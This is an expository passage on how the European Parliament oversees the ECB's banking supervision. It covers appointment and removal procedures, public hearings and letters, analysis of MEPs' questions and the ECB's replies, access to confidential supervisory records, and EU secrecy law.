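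The full Parliament approved Buch on 3 October by 357 votes to 195, with 42 abstentions. It took less than three weeks, though it normally allows itself six. The Council appointed her on 19 October, according to IEU Monitoring (2023), and her term began on 1 January 2024.

MEPs returned to the matter that month in the European Parliament's yearly resolution, *Banking Union* (2024). They regretted that the ECB had disregarded their feedback and urged it to take their opinion into account next time. The ECB published a reply on nine topics from the resolution, but did not address the choice of its own Chair.

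### The Vice-Chair's route

Since the Vice-Chair comes from the Executive Board, the ECB has at most six people to choose from, and governments have already picked all of them. There is no vacancy notice or shortlist. The ECB sends Parliament one name with its reasons, and the hearing, the two votes and the Council's decision follow as they do for the Chair.

Frank Elderson of the Netherlands is Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board. According to the European Parliament's *Appointment of the Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board* (2026), he joined the Executive Board in December 2020 for eight years, and the Council made him Vice-Chair in February 2021 for five. His term as Vice-Chair was therefore due to end almost three years before his term on the Executive Board. In December 2025 the ECB proposed a second term as Vice-Chair to close that gap.

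ECON approved Frank Elderson's reappointment on 29 January 2026 by 35 votes to 11, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs give green light to reappointment of Frank Elderson*, 2026). The plenary approved it on 10 February by 434 votes to 169, with 44 abstentions (European Parliament, *European Central Bank*, 2026). The Council extended his term on 17 February, and he will stay until 14 December 2028 (ECB, 2026).

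Only the Chair is barred from a second term. To serve a second term as Vice-Chair, Elderson had to return to Parliament and defend five years of work before MEPs who could refuse him, which a Chair never has to do. But a refusal would have had a limited effect on him, because he would have kept his seat on the Executive Board and his vote on interest rates.

### Removing a Chair

Only the ECB can propose removing the Chair, and only if the Chair no longer meets the conditions for doing the job or has committed serious misconduct. ECON and the plenary then vote on the proposal, and if Parliament approves it, the Council may dismiss the Chair by qualified majority.

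Parliament or the Council can tell the ECB that it considers the conditions for removal met. The ECB then has four weeks to give its view in writing. If the ECB disagrees, the procedure ends.

Poor supervision alone is not a ground for dismissal. If a large bank collapsed and MEPs blamed the Chair, they could criticise her in public and ask the ECB to consider whether she had committed misconduct, but they could not hold a vote of no confidence. This is a gap in accountability, but a Chair who could lose her job over one unpopular decision would be less independent.

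Parliament's vote can also protect a Chair, because without it the ECB and the governments could agree to remove someone who had been too strict with banks in influential countries. Nouy and Enria both served their full terms, so nobody knows how the removal procedure would work in practice.

MEPs have even less power over the Vice-Chair's removal. The Court of Justice must first retire the Vice-Chair from the Executive Board. The ECB may then propose ending the supervisory role as well, and Parliament and the Council decide on the proposal.

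### Where Parliament can only give an opinion

Parliament's veto gives it more power than it has over appointments to the Executive Board, where its vote against a candidate is not binding. In October 2012 MEPs voted against Yves Mersch, the head of Luxembourg's central bank, to protest the all-male Executive Board, but the European Council appointed him anyway.

Most such votes are less contentious. Parltrack's *European Central Bank* (2023) records that on 17 October 2023, two weeks after the vote on Buch, MEPs endorsed Piero Cipollone for the Executive Board by 509 votes to 54, with 40 abstentions. His majority was much larger than Buch's, though MEPs could have rejected her and had no power to stop him. The difference may have little to do with the two candidates, since nobody had asked MEPs for a preference on Cipollone and then ignored it.

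The latest vacancies show how little choice is left by the time Parliament gives its opinion. The Brussels Times' *France and Germany candidates set for crucial ECB leadership vote* (2026) reported in November that governments had put forward two candidates, Laurence Boone of France and Markus Brunnermeier of Germany, for two seats on the Executive Board. MEPs have no alternative candidates to consider, and the European Council will make the decision.

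### What the veto is worth

A veto lets MEPs reject an unacceptable candidate, but it does little to help them choose between two acceptable ones. Rejecting Buch would not have given them Delgado, because the ECB could have nominated another applicant or reopened the search. ECB Banking Supervision might then have started 2024 without a Chair. MEPs would have shared the blame for the vacancy, which is why Renew voted for a nominee the committee had not wanted.

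The veto may still influence the ECB before anyone votes, because the Governing Council has a reason to leave a candidate off the list if it expects MEPs to reject them. The voting record would not show this effect. Enria's near-unanimous approval could mean that MEPs approve candidates with little scrutiny, or that the ECB had picked someone it knew they would like. Buch's case is more informative because the ECB knew that MEPs preferred someone else, went ahead, and still got its majority. The veto probably keeps out candidates most MEPs would reject, but it does not get MEPs their first choice.

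The ECB has a reasonable defence. Its President, Christine Lagarde, said that the Governing Council had followed the rules, and those rules give the coordinators no right to rank the candidates. If the ECB had to accept their ranking, MEPs would in effect appoint the Chair from the shortlist. Candidates would have a reason to court the political groups, and governments would have one more post to bargain over. But the ECB could at least have explained publicly why it set the coordinators' views aside. Requiring it to do so would reduce its independence very little.

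MEPs have tried to influence the choice earlier, through the make-up of the shortlist. In the 2024 resolution they repeated a commitment to disregard lists that are not gender-balanced. The European Parliament's *Banking Union* (2026), adopted in April, is softer and gives "precedence" to balanced shortlists. MEPs could enforce such a condition by rejecting the ECB's choice from a list they object to.

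The single five-year term makes the Chair more independent but weakens Parliament's veto. Because Buch cannot be reappointed, the ECB, the governments and Parliament cannot use the prospect of a second term to influence how she treats a bank. MEPs therefore have the most influence over a candidate in the weeks before the vote, but they can get little more than promises in that time. In the Bundesbank's *Introductory statement*, Buch told them that their oversight was "key to ensuring the democratic legitimacy of supervision" and promised to work closely with Parliament. If she fell short, they could raise it at later hearings but could not vote on her again.

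Parliament keeps some leverage over the ECB, which has to propose a new candidate every five years. The committee backed Enria by 42 votes to 1 but Buch by only 29 to 23, which suggests that Parliament could refuse a candidate if the ECB disregards its preference again. Yon-Courtin said that ECON had used its veto before and would use it again, although MEPs have never rejected a candidate for Chair. Elderson's term ends on 14 December 2028 and Buch's on 31 December, so the ECB will probably need Parliament's approval for both posts within the same few months. MEPs could then hold back their vote on one nominee until they are satisfied with the other, much as they used the EBA amendment in 2013.

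## Questioning the ECB in public: reports, hearings and letters

Once a Chair takes office, she needs little from Parliament, so for her five-year term MEPs rely mainly on asking questions and judging the answers. They do much of this in public. Akbik and ECB staff have each counted and classified these exchanges, with somewhat different results.

### The annual report, the hearings and the letters

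Early each year the ECB reports on its supervisory work to Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the Eurogroup. The Interinstitutional Agreement requires the report to cover staffing, the supervision budget, the fees banks pay and the separation of supervision from monetary policy, among other subjects. MEPs can read a confidential draft before the Chair presents the report to ECON in public. Since 2017 the ECB has also responded to Parliament's yearly resolution on the banking union. Dreher and colleagues list this as an informal practice because no rule requires it.

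The Agreement also provides for two ordinary public hearings a year with the Chair. The Chair usually makes three appearances a year, two at these hearings and one to present the annual report. ECON can also invite the Chair to extra hearings. In March 2023 it held an extra joint hearing with the heads of ECB supervision and the EBA about the collapses of Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank.

MEPs can write to the Chair at any time. Their questions go through ECON's chair, the ECB must answer within five weeks, and both institutions publish the exchange. *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision* describes the replies as timely, although the ECB often answers several letters from the same MEP in a single document.

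Parliament and the ECB have also developed other contacts. ECON's yearly visit to the ECB has included a session on supervision since 2015. Every quarter since 2020, the ECB has sent Parliament an updated list of the banks it supervises. The Chair also meets the Banking Union Working Group, a subgroup of ECON, in private.

### How a hearing runs

ECON questioned Claudia Buch on 2 July 2026. She named no individual banks in *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (Buch, 2026), which began with the risks from wars, higher tariffs and new AI models that could help attackers break into banks' computer systems. She told MEPs that more than 85% of the banks under European supervision were using AI tools, and that the ECB's inspections and tests had found weaknesses in essential cybersecurity measures. She then argued that higher capital requirements since the financial crisis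 had not stopped banks from lending, and that the EU could simplify its capital rules without weakening them. She also called for a European deposit insurance scheme, because deposit protection is still national.

A large part of that statement concerned laws that the ECB applies but does not write. This is understandable in a year when the Commission was preparing a report on the banking sector. But when the Chair opens with legislation, it invites questions on that subject and leaves less of the short question time for the ECB's own supervision.

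At the hearing on 18 November 2024, Buch had five minutes for her opening statement, followed by ten question slots, according to the transcript (European Parliament, 2024). In each of the first eight, the MEP had a minute and a half to ask and Buch had three minutes to answer, with a quick follow-up if time allowed. The last two slots allowed one minute for the question and two for the answer. In total, MEPs were guaranteed 14 minutes for questions, and Buch had 28 minutes to reply. If time was left, the committee's chair could give two-minute slots to others who asked for the floor, taking account of the size of their political groups.

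The European Parliament's *Public Hearing with Claudia Buch* (2025) is the transcript of the annual report hearing on 27 March 2025. The Polish MEP Hanna Gronkiewicz-Waltz, from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), spoke first and asked what the supervisors had done about banks still operating in Russia, naming Raiffeisen Bank International and UniCredit. Buch replied that the ECB was not the authority for sanctions and that, as usual, she would not discuss individual banks. But she added that the ECB had told banks, partly through binding decisions, how it expected them to withdraw, and that their overall exposure had fallen by roughly two thirds.

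Jonás Fernández, who had opposed Buch's appointment, went next. He asked about doubts that the US Federal Reserve would be willing to lend dollars to other central banks, about stablecoins (crypto-assets designed to keep a fixed value) and about the digital euro, the ECB's planned electronic form of cash. Enikő Győri, a Hungarian from the right-wing Patriots for Europe, also asked about the digital euro, and about whether Europe should still apply the Basel III capital standards if the United States did not. Buch answered both at length and repeatedly pointed out that such decisions belonged to legislators or the Commission.

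Of these three MEPs, only Gronkiewicz-Waltz asked about something the supervisor had done. The reply gave her a useful figure for the banking sector but did not show whether the banks she had named were responsible for the fall. Two of the three also asked the head of supervision about a central banking project, so ECON members do not always limit their questions to the witness's responsibilities.

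### What MEPs asked between 2013 and 2018

Akbik collected 283 letters and the records of 13 public hearings from October 2013 to April 2018. MEPs wrote 150 of the letters, and nearly all the others were the ECB's replies. Akbik divided the letters and hearings into 706 single-topic questions, 337 from letters and 369 from hearings, and classified each by what the MEP wanted from the ECB: information, a justification of its conduct, a change in a decision, or sanctions against someone responsible.

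In 111 questions that fitted none of these, MEPs asked for the ECB's opinion, typically on a draft law or a problem in their own country. Akbik does not count such requests as oversight, because they do not concern anything the ECB has done. They made up 22% of the questions in hearings and 9% of those in letters. MEPs steering a banking law through Parliament were the most likely to ask them in hearings.

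Akbik concludes that about a fifth of the questions in hearings were wasted. An ECB official disputed this at a workshop in 2018, arguing that both institutions gain from exchanging views on financial legislation. Such advice can be useful, but MEPs can also get it from the ECB's formal opinions on draft laws, whereas the Chair appears in public only about three times a year.

Of the 595 questions that concerned the ECB's conduct, 49.7% sought information and 36.3% sought justification. MEPs asked for a change in 73 cases and for sanctions in ten, all of them by letter. Akbik calls requests for information and justification "weak" oversight because they do not press the ECB to do anything differently. This label is based on what the MEP demands, so a "weak" question can still be awkward. A precise request to explain why one bank received an exception can be harder to deal with than a general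 call to be tougher on all banks.

Individual banks were by far the most common subject, coming up in 278 of the 706 questions. The banks that drew the most attention were close to failing or had done badly in stress tests, which simulate a recession to see how much capital a bank would lose. They included Monte dei Paschi di Siena and Banco Popular. Questions about individual banks are also the ones that secrecy rules most often prevent the ECB from answering fully.

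Different MEPs were active in hearings and in letters. Speaking time in hearings depends on the size of the political group, so the EPP and the Socialists each supplied 29% of the speakers. The most active letter writers came from two smaller groups on the left, GUE-NGL (24%) and the Greens (17%). Nationality also mattered, as Portuguese MEPs made up 23% of the letter writers, more than the Germans, at a time when several Portuguese banks were in trouble.

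The range of interests makes it hard for MEPs to press one point together. Parliament has no opposition whose job is to attack the ECB, and members often took their questions from the week's financial news. They were more persistent when something had gone wrong. Nearly two thirds of the questions in hearings followed up on an issue already raised, compared with 41% in letters. Akbik counted these as follow-ups even when a different MEP asked, so the figures measure how long an issue stayed under discussion, not how persistently one member pursued it.

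### What the ECB answered

Akbik sorted the replies into three kinds. An explicit reply deals with the substance of the question. An intermediate reply is partial, promises an answer later or refers the MEP to another authority. In a non-reply, the ECB avoids the question or refuses to answer it.

| What MEPs wanted | Questions | Explicit reply | Intermediate reply | Non-reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
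| Information | 296 | 142 | 114 | 40 |
| Justification | 216 | 152 | 39 | 25 |
| Change of decision or conduct | 73 | 37 | 34 | 2 |
| Sanctions | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Opinion on policy | 111 | 94 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 706 | 429 | 204 | 73 |

Akbik's figure of 47.45% for explicit replies, which leaves out requests for policy views, should be about 56%. Akbik subtracts the 94 replies on policy from the 429 explicit replies, but divides the remaining 335 by all 706 questions instead of the 595 about the ECB's conduct. Roughly a third of those 595 questions received an intermediate reply and 11% received none.

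The ECB was most forthcoming when MEPs asked its opinion of other institutions' legislation. It replied explicitly to 85% of requests for its opinion, 70% of requests for justification and 48% of requests for information. MEPs were therefore more likely to get the ECB's justification for its actions than the facts they needed to judge them. When MEPs requested a change, an explicit reply was usually a clear refusal or a defence of the existing policy. The ECB moved towards what MEPs wanted in only one dispute, over its 2017 guidance on bad loans.

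Explicit answers did not always satisfy MEPs, as the case of Deutsche Bank shows. In the 2016 stress test, the ECB let the bank count the proceeds from selling its stake in the Chinese bank Hua Xia, although the sale was not due to close until the end of the year. MEPs sent nine letters asking why, drawing on a *Financial Times* report that the bank had received special treatment. The ECB gave almost the same reply each time. Danièle Nouy, then the Chair, explained that the ECB regarded completion of the sale as a formality, and that other banks claiming to be in a similar position had not asked for the exception. Many MEPs remained unconvinced and raised the matter again at the hearing that November.

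In another 95 replies, the ECB told MEPs that the matter was not its responsibility. Many of these replies were correct. The EBA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, design the stress tests. The Single Resolution Board and the Commission deal with failed banks, and national authorities handle consumer protection and money laundering. But having so many responsible bodies also makes it easy to pass a question on. In its first report on the SSM, the Commission mildly criticised the ECB for blaming the EBA for flaws in the stress tests when the ECB shared responsibility for their quality.

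Banif, a small Portuguese bank that Banco de Portugal supervised directly, was a harder case. The authorities wound it up in December 2015, after the ECB had approved a limit on its access to central bank funding. Over the following year, the Portuguese MEP Nuno Melo sent twelve letters asking about the ECB's role and about its Vice-President, Vítor Constâncio, a former governor of Banco de Portugal. The Chair of the Supervisory Board repeatedly directed him to Banco de Portugal, which was the right authority for questions about supervision. But the limit on funding was a central banking decision, so Melo's questions concerned both the supervisory and central banking sides of the ECB, as well as a national authority that doesn't answer to the European Parliament.

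Some questions in hearings also went unanswered because time ran out. Akbik found 49 replies that evaded the question or omitted it for lack of time, and attributes most of those in hearings to the Chair having taken too long over another question. MEPs make this more likely when they ask three questions in a minute and a half, which also lets the Chair choose which one to answer.

### Fewer letters since 2019

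According to ECB figures reported by Dreher and colleagues, the Chair received 51 letters from MEPs, attended 15 public hearings and had 12 closed-door meetings with the Banking Union Working Group during the parliamentary term from July 2019 to July 2024. The notes to their chart list 16 hearings, so one of the two counts is slightly off.

The number of letters fell from about 33 a year to about ten. The earlier rate comes from Akbik's 150 letters, which arrived over four and a half years, with 102 of them in 2016 and 2017 alone. One reason for the fall is that several Italian, Spanish and Portuguese banks were failing or close to it in the earlier period. MEPs may also have learned how little they could get in writing. Akbik describes members who asked about the same bank several times and then gave up, knowing they had no legal means to force an answer. The ECB's figures don't show how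 much each reason mattered, but letters about central banking also fell, which suggests that secrecy about banks was not the only reason.

ECB staff used a large language model to sort the questions by topic. In hearings, 33% of the questions concerned EU policy and the main banking union issues, 28% risks to financial stability and 21% supervisory practices. In letters, 43% concerned supervisory decisions already taken, 24% risks and how supervisors were responding to them, and 17% particular banks. MEPs therefore do most of their detailed checking of the ECB's actions by letter, and their use of letters has declined.

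These shares are not directly comparable with Akbik's, because the ECB classified questions by subject and did not record what the MEP wanted or whether the reply dealt with it. A question about supervisory practices could challenge them or just ask for an explanation. But in both sets of figures, hearings attract more questions about policy, and letters attract more about specific decisions.

Buch has appeared before ECON at least seven times in the term that began in July 2024. She came in November 2024, in March, July and October 2025, in March and July 2026, and most recently on 1 December 2026 (ECB, *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, 2026). This continues the usual pattern of three hearings a year.

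MEPs have also continued to ask about policy. According to Agence Europe's *Claudia Buch warns against weakening EU banking prudential rules*, the Luxembourg conservative Fernand Kartheiser asked in November 2024 whether all the national, European and international banking rules were really necessary. Buch answered that the rules were a response to risks and that banking crises were costly. In July 2025 she was still defending the standards, and Agence Europe's *Claudia Buch warns against simplification that would lead to weakening of rules* quoted her calling lower resilience "a dangerous road to go down". MEPs have good reason to ask, since they may have to vote on these rules. But Buch does not set the rules, so her answers give Parliament little basis for judging her own work.

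To help it prepare, ECON requests papers, usually from a standing panel of banking experts, and the European Parliament's research staff write briefings on the banking union. Akbik thinks the background notes for each hearing have partly reduced the ECB's advantage in expertise. The gap is still wide, because neither the experts nor the staff can see the ECB's files on individual banks.

### Finance ministers and national parliaments

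The Eurogroup also questions the Chair, at least twice a year. In 2013 the ECB and the Council signed a Memorandum of Understanding that largely mirrors the agreement with Parliament. The Eurogroup discussions are confidential, but the ECB now publishes the written overview it prepares for them. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), for the meeting of 9 November, is still marked "ECB-RESTRICTED".

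Buch reported there that the ECB had required every bank under its supervision to submit a plan by the end of October for dealing with the risks from the most advanced AI models, and was now assessing the plans. She also put banks' lending to AI-related firms at about €62 billion, or 1.2% of their lending commitments to companies. Much of the rest overlapped with her July statement to ECON, which she cited in the first footnote. Akbik had already observed that ministers and MEPs seemed to discuss the same topics with the Chair.

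The overviews therefore make it less likely that governments receive a very different written account, but they do not show what the ministers ask. A minister who wanted gentler treatment for a bank at home could raise it in that meeting without voters finding out, whereas MEPs who speak up for a bank in a hearing at least do so on the record.

National parliaments have their own rights under Article 21 of the SSM Regulation. The ECB sends them its annual report directly, and they can reply with reasoned observations or ask for written answers. The Article sets no deadline for these answers, while questions from MEPs have a five-week deadline. When a parliament invites the Chair or another Board member to discuss its country's banks, a representative of the national supervisor must also take part.

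That last requirement makes it harder for each supervisor to refer questions to the other. In the Banif case, the ECB referred Melo to an authority that ECON could not question. A parliamentary committee in Lisbon could question both supervisors together. But ECB visits to national parliaments happen only occasionally, and Akbik found them too irregular to assess as she assessed ECON's hearings.

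### How ECON questions the ECB about interest rates

On monetary policy, ECON holds the quarterly Monetary Dialogue with the ECB's President and hears other members of the Executive Board on particular subjects. The Vice-President presents the annual report to the committee. Parliament then debates its resolution in plenary with the President present, and since 2016 the ECB has published written feedback on the resolution. MEPs also write more letters about monetary policy than about supervision. According to Dreher and colleagues, the ECB sent 175 replies on central banking between 2019 and 2024, while MEPs sent 51 letters about supervision.

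The written rules are stronger for supervision than for central banking, but MEPs wrote most when the ECB was at the centre of a crisis. Replies on central banking peaked in 2015 and 2016, during the Greek debt crisis and the start of large-scale bond buying, and MEPs wrote often again in the first year of the pandemic. A legal deadline for the answer seems to matter less to them than whether voters care about the subject.

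Dreher and colleagues also applied a language model to the transcripts of 100 quarterly hearings from 1999 to 2024. Monetary policy, the state of the economy and economic governance (which includes the EU's rules on government budgets) accounted for around 70% of the questions in the last term, a larger share than in earlier terms. The share on monetary policy peaked at around 40% in June 2022, when the Governing Council signalled that it would raise interest rates. MEPs asked more about monetary policy when inflation was high, with a correlation of 0.58 in the last term and 0.42 over the whole period. The higher figure is not very precise, because a single term has only about 20 quarterly hearings.

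The pattern fits the argument that a clear target makes oversight easier. At the first Monetary Dialogue of 2026, Christine Lagarde credited the ECB's decisions with bringing inflation under control, and conceded that many people still believed prices were rising faster than they were (European Interest, *MEPs quiz ECB's Lagarde on future steps of the ECB*, 2026). In supervision, MEPs usually ask questions only after a bank gets into trouble or a newspaper runs a story.

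Earlier studies cited by Akbik found that the ECB President often repeated at the Monetary Dialogue what journalists had already heard at the press conference, and that in the early years MEPs preferred debating general economic policy to challenging the ECB's performance. Akbik accepts that the questions have since become more frequent and more relevant. The Supervisory Board holds no press conference after its meetings, so MEPs have a better chance of hearing something new from its Chair.

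Accountability for monetary policy has improved in several ways without any change in the law. Since June 2022, MEPs in the first round of questions have been able to follow up on the President's answer. The ECB has published more detailed accounts of its monetary policy meetings, as Parliament had requested. Between October 2020 and July 2024, ECON held ten public sessions on the digital euro with the Executive Board member in charge, some of which covered design choices that the Governing Council had not yet approved. MEPs have nothing similar for supervisory decisions on banks.

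The June 2023 Exchange of Letters also covers how hearings should run and how the institutions publish written questions and answers. Dreher and colleagues note that the Governing Council and three bodies in Parliament backed the letters beforehand. The letters largely record what the ECB was already doing, so their main value is that they make it harder for a later President to end these practices.

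### What the Interinstitutional Agreement added to the questioning

The ECB and Akbik judge these practices differently. Dreher and colleagues see the growing number of exchanges and new formats as showing the ECB's commitment to being accountable. They count more frequent closed-door meetings among the distinctive features of oversight of banking supervision.

Akbik places the early years of ECB supervision in a category called "Transparency". MEPs mostly asked for information and reasons, and the ECB mostly explained itself without changing course. A higher category, "Answerability", would require the Chair to consistently explain and defend the ECB's conduct in substance.

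Akbik's verdict rests on better evidence about the quality of the exchanges, because she judged the answers while the ECB's staff counted meetings and topics. The staff were also assessing their own employer. However, Akbik's data stop in April 2018, so they cover only the supervisor's first years, when many questions were about how the new body was organised, and include no answers from Enria or Buch. They also leave out what was said in confidential meetings. An ECB official told Akbik that more information can be shared there, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

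Neither account isolates the effect of the Interinstitutional Agreement. The ECB supervised no banks before November 2014, so there is no earlier period to compare with. The nearest comparison is monetary policy, where MEPs had regular hearings, written answers, yearly visits and feedback on their resolutions for years without a binding agreement. MEPs also wrote more letters about monetary policy than about supervision. Public questioning on supervision would therefore probably have been much the same if Parliament and the ECB had relied on practice alone.

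For hearings and letters, the Agreement mainly provides certainty, because a reluctant Chair could not cut the number of hearings or leave a letter unanswered for months without breaking a written commitment. No Chair has tried to do either, so this commitment has constrained the ECB little so far. MEPs could have developed their other rights simply by asking, but not the veto over appointments or the access to internal records.

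MEPs could also get more out of the channels they have. Akbik found that the ECB gave way in the 2017 dispute over bad loans when members from several groups pressed the same point, backed by legal advice. With 14 minutes of guaranteed questions, ECON could agree beforehand to examine two or three decisions and leave legislation to a separate meeting. This would require no rule change, but the larger groups would have to give up some variety in their questions, and members would have fewer chances to ask about a bank from their home country.

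## Getting access to confidential supervisory records

Secrecy law would limit even a well-organised committee. It restricts the ECB most tightly on individual banks, the subject MEPs ask about most. The 2013 agreement therefore gives some MEPs access to documents and discussions that are closed to the public.

### The record of Supervisory Board meetings

The agreement between the European Parliament and the ECB entitles ECON to a record of the Supervisory Board's proceedings "that enables an understanding of the discussions", along with an annotated list of decisions. The committee should therefore be able to tell roughly why the Board decided as it did. The ECB says it sends ECON an account of every meeting.

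A record of this kind can contain much less than minutes would. The Agreement does not require the ECB to name speakers or report votes. The ECB also writes the record itself, and MEPs have nothing to check it against. The Agreement sets no deadline for delivering the record either. Fromage points out in *Democratic Accountability in the Banking Union* that the Single Resolution Board, which has a similar agreement with Parliament, must deliver its records within six weeks of each meeting. The ECB could deliver its record too late for ECON to use at the next hearing and still break no rule.

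It is not entirely clear how much the records reveal. Akbik calls them confidential in one passage, but in another writes that MEPs read a non-confidential version that summarises the discussions. Both descriptions could be right if the ECB removes anything that would identify a bank and Parliament still keeps the document from the public. In that case, an MEP could learn that the Board had discussed banks with many bad loans, but not what it had demanded of any one of them.

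Parliament must protect any material the ECB sends it and tell the ECB which safeguards it has put in place. It must use the material only for the purpose for which it was sent, and ask for the ECB's consent before showing it to anyone else. The ECB can also ask Parliament to keep a list of everyone with access.

Parliament sees more of the ECB's supervision than of its monetary policy, but the public sees more of monetary policy. The ECB publishes accounts of its monetary policy meetings, while the supervisory record goes only to the committee. Parliament's stronger rights have therefore not made supervision more open to citizens.

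### The formal confidential meetings

ECON's chair can also ask the Chair of the Supervisory Board for a special confidential meeting. The request must be in writing and explain why Parliament needs the meeting to exercise its powers. The only MEPs who may attend are ECON's chair and vice-chairs, normally five in all. Each side can bring two staff members, and by agreement the ECB's other representatives on the Supervisory Board or its senior supervisors can join. The meeting can cover any part of the ECB's supervisory work.

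Nobody may take minutes of the discussion, record it, or make a statement to the media. Each time, every participant signs a declaration not to reveal the discussion to any third person. The MEPs and their staff take on secrecy duties equivalent to those of the ECB's supervisors, and Parliament is supposed to have a procedure for dealing with breaches.

A vice-chair who learned in such a meeting that the ECB had mishandled a bank could not tell her political group or the rest of ECON, which has about 60 members. She could vote differently on the next candidate for Chair, but she couldn't explain her vote. She could also ask sharper questions at the next public hearing, as long as they revealed nothing confidential.

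The ECB also has some control over these meetings, because the two sides must agree on a date and have no deadline for doing so. The Agreement also provides that the law may restrict what the Chair can disclose, even in the meeting.

These meetings had not taken place by October 2018, when an ECB official discussed them at a workshop that Akbik reports on. It is unclear from the public evidence whether any have been held since. Fromage, whose research runs to April 2022, writes that confidential oral discussions have taken place before hearings, but she cites a passage in which Akbik describes a different, informal kind of meeting. Dreher and colleagues list the formal meetings among the ECB's obligations without saying whether any have been held. The ban on minutes and press statements makes the meetings hard to trace, but it protects what people say in them and would not obviously prevent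 the ECB or the Parliament from publishing a yearly count.

### The closed-door meetings that do take place

Before a public hearing, the Chair of the Supervisory Board meets ECON's chair, vice-chairs and the coordinators of all political groups to organise the agenda. According to Akbik, participants describe these meetings as much more confrontational than the hearings, with "tough" language often missing in public. The Chair's private meetings with the Banking Union Working Group are also informal.

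The informal meetings have the advantage of being regular, and the coordinators' meeting includes every political group, whereas the five leaders of ECON may come from only some of them. But the Chair's duty of secrecy also applies in these meetings. If she may not identify a bank to outsiders, she may not identify it to a coordinator just because the public is absent. Only the formal meetings have conditions written for exchanging confidential information.

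| Channel | Who has access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Record of proceedings | ECON | ECB must consent before anyone else sees it |
| Special confidential meeting | ECON's chair and vice-chairs, plus two staff | No minutes or press statements, signed declaration each time |
| Meeting before a hearing | ECON's chair, vice-chairs and group coordinators | No agreed procedure for sharing bank secrets |
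| Banking Union Working Group | Members of the subgroup | No agreed procedure for sharing bank secrets |
| Audit | European Court of Auditors | Covers only the ECB's operational efficiency |

### What the secrecy law forbids

Articles 53 to 62 of Directive 2013/36/EU, the EU's main law on bank licensing and supervision, set the rules on professional secrecy. Supervisors may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual bank. The SSM Regulation and the ECB's Statute apply these rules to the ECB's supervisory staff.

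The Directive has several exceptions. Supervisors can give evidence in criminal cases and publish the results of stress tests. Once a bank is bankrupt or in compulsory liquidation, they can disclose some confidential information in civil or commercial court proceedings. They can also pass information to each other, to central banks and to certain other public bodies. Article 59 lets each member state share confidential information with its own parliament's committees of inquiry and its own court of auditors, provided they have a precise mandate, strictly need the information and accept equivalent secrecy.

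That last exception applies to national bodies. A committee of inquiry in Madrid could see confidential material under Spanish law, while the European Parliament, which oversees the ECB directly, depends mainly on the terms it negotiated in 2013. MEPs can't put all the blame on the ECB, because Parliament adopted the Directive together with the Council, as Danièle Nouy reminded MEPs who questioned the secrecy rules in 2017.

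Any EU citizen or resident also has a right of access to ECB documents under a 2004 ECB decision, but the ECB must refuse if disclosure would undermine certain public or private interests. Van Cleynenbreugel (2021) argues that the ECB has been subject to looser transparency rules than the EU's general principle of openness would suggest, in both monetary policy and supervision. He finds this hard to reconcile with the position of national supervisors and the Single Resolution Board.

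The Agreement also requires the ECB to release non-confidential information about a bank that has been wound up, once the secrecy restrictions no longer apply. This adds little openness, since information that is no longer secret would be the easiest to obtain anyway.

### The reasons for secrecy

The most serious reason to keep supervisory records confidential is the risk of a bank run. If depositors learn that the supervisor is worried, each has a reason to withdraw money before the others do, and a bank that might have recovered can fail within days. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion after the bank announced losses on its bonds and a plan to raise capital. The bank published that news itself, so supervisory secrecy does not prevent every run, but the case shows how little time a bank has once depositors lose confidence.

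Supervisors also depend on banks to be candid. Nouy called confidentiality "essential for an open supervisory dialogue", because banks need to trust the supervisor to handle sensitive information properly. This argument has limits, since banks must hand over data by law and the ECB can inspect and fine them. Candour matters more for things a reporting form does not capture, such as an executive's private doubts about a new business line. Banks would probably stop writing such doubts down if they expected them to appear in a newspaper.

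The third consideration is competition. Supervisory files describe a bank's business plans, large customers and weaknesses, which a rival could exploit. Akbik notes that EU supervisors may not disclose information that would endanger a bank's competitive position.

Most of these reasons for confidentiality weaken as the information ages. A run cannot start at a bank that has already closed, and a ten-year-old business plan is of little use to a rival. The need for candour is the exception, because a banker deciding what to tell the supervisor today may care whether it will become public, even much later.

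### What counts as confidential after Baumeister

For a long time, supervisors could treat almost anything in their files as confidential. The Court of Justice narrowed what counts as confidential in *Baumeister* (case C-15/16) on 19 June 2018. Ewald Baumeister had lost money with Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that turned out to be a fraud. He asked BaFin, the German supervisor, for audit reports, internal opinions and correspondence about the firm. BaFin refused, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required BaFin to keep secret.

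The judges held that information is not confidential just because it sits in a supervisor's file. It has to meet two conditions:

1. It is not already public.
2. Its disclosure would probably harm the interests of the person who supplied it, the interests of a third party, or the proper functioning of supervision.

Business secrets normally stop counting as secret after five years, unless the party relying on secrecy shows that they are still essential to its commercial position or a third party's. This presumption doesn't cover information that supervisors keep confidential for other reasons, such as protecting their methods and strategy.

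*Baumeister* concerned the EU's law on investment firms, but the secrecy clause in the banking directive is very similar. Three months later, in *Buccioni* (case C-594/16), the Court ruled on the banking directive itself. It allowed supervisors to disclose confidential information about a bank in compulsory liquidation to someone who needed it to bring a civil claim, even if that person had not yet gone to court.

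*Baumeister* makes supervisory records modestly more open. The judgment defines what supervisors must keep secret, but member states remain free to protect more than that, and the ECB can also refuse requests on separate grounds in its own access rules. After the ruling, though, supervisors can no longer use EU professional secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse. A supervisor who invokes it over a document from eight years ago has to be able to explain what harm disclosure would do now.

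### The case for openness and the American comparison

Nobody can judge a supervisor without knowing what it did. Akbik adds that openness leaves less room for arbitrary decisions, and that banks have more reason to follow the rules when they can see how supervisors apply them. Secrecy protects the supervisor as well as the bank. If the ECB spots a problem and waits too long to act, the secrecy rules that protect the bank's depositors also hide the delay.

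Akbik describes a "huge gap" between American and European practice in publishing supervisory data. American regulators publish detailed quarterly accounts for each bank, and formal enforcement orders are generally public. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, an inspector general reviews how the bank's supervisor performed and publishes the review. In April 2023, within two months of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, the Federal Reserve went further and released a critical report on its own supervision of the bank, along with internal documents it would normally have kept confidential.

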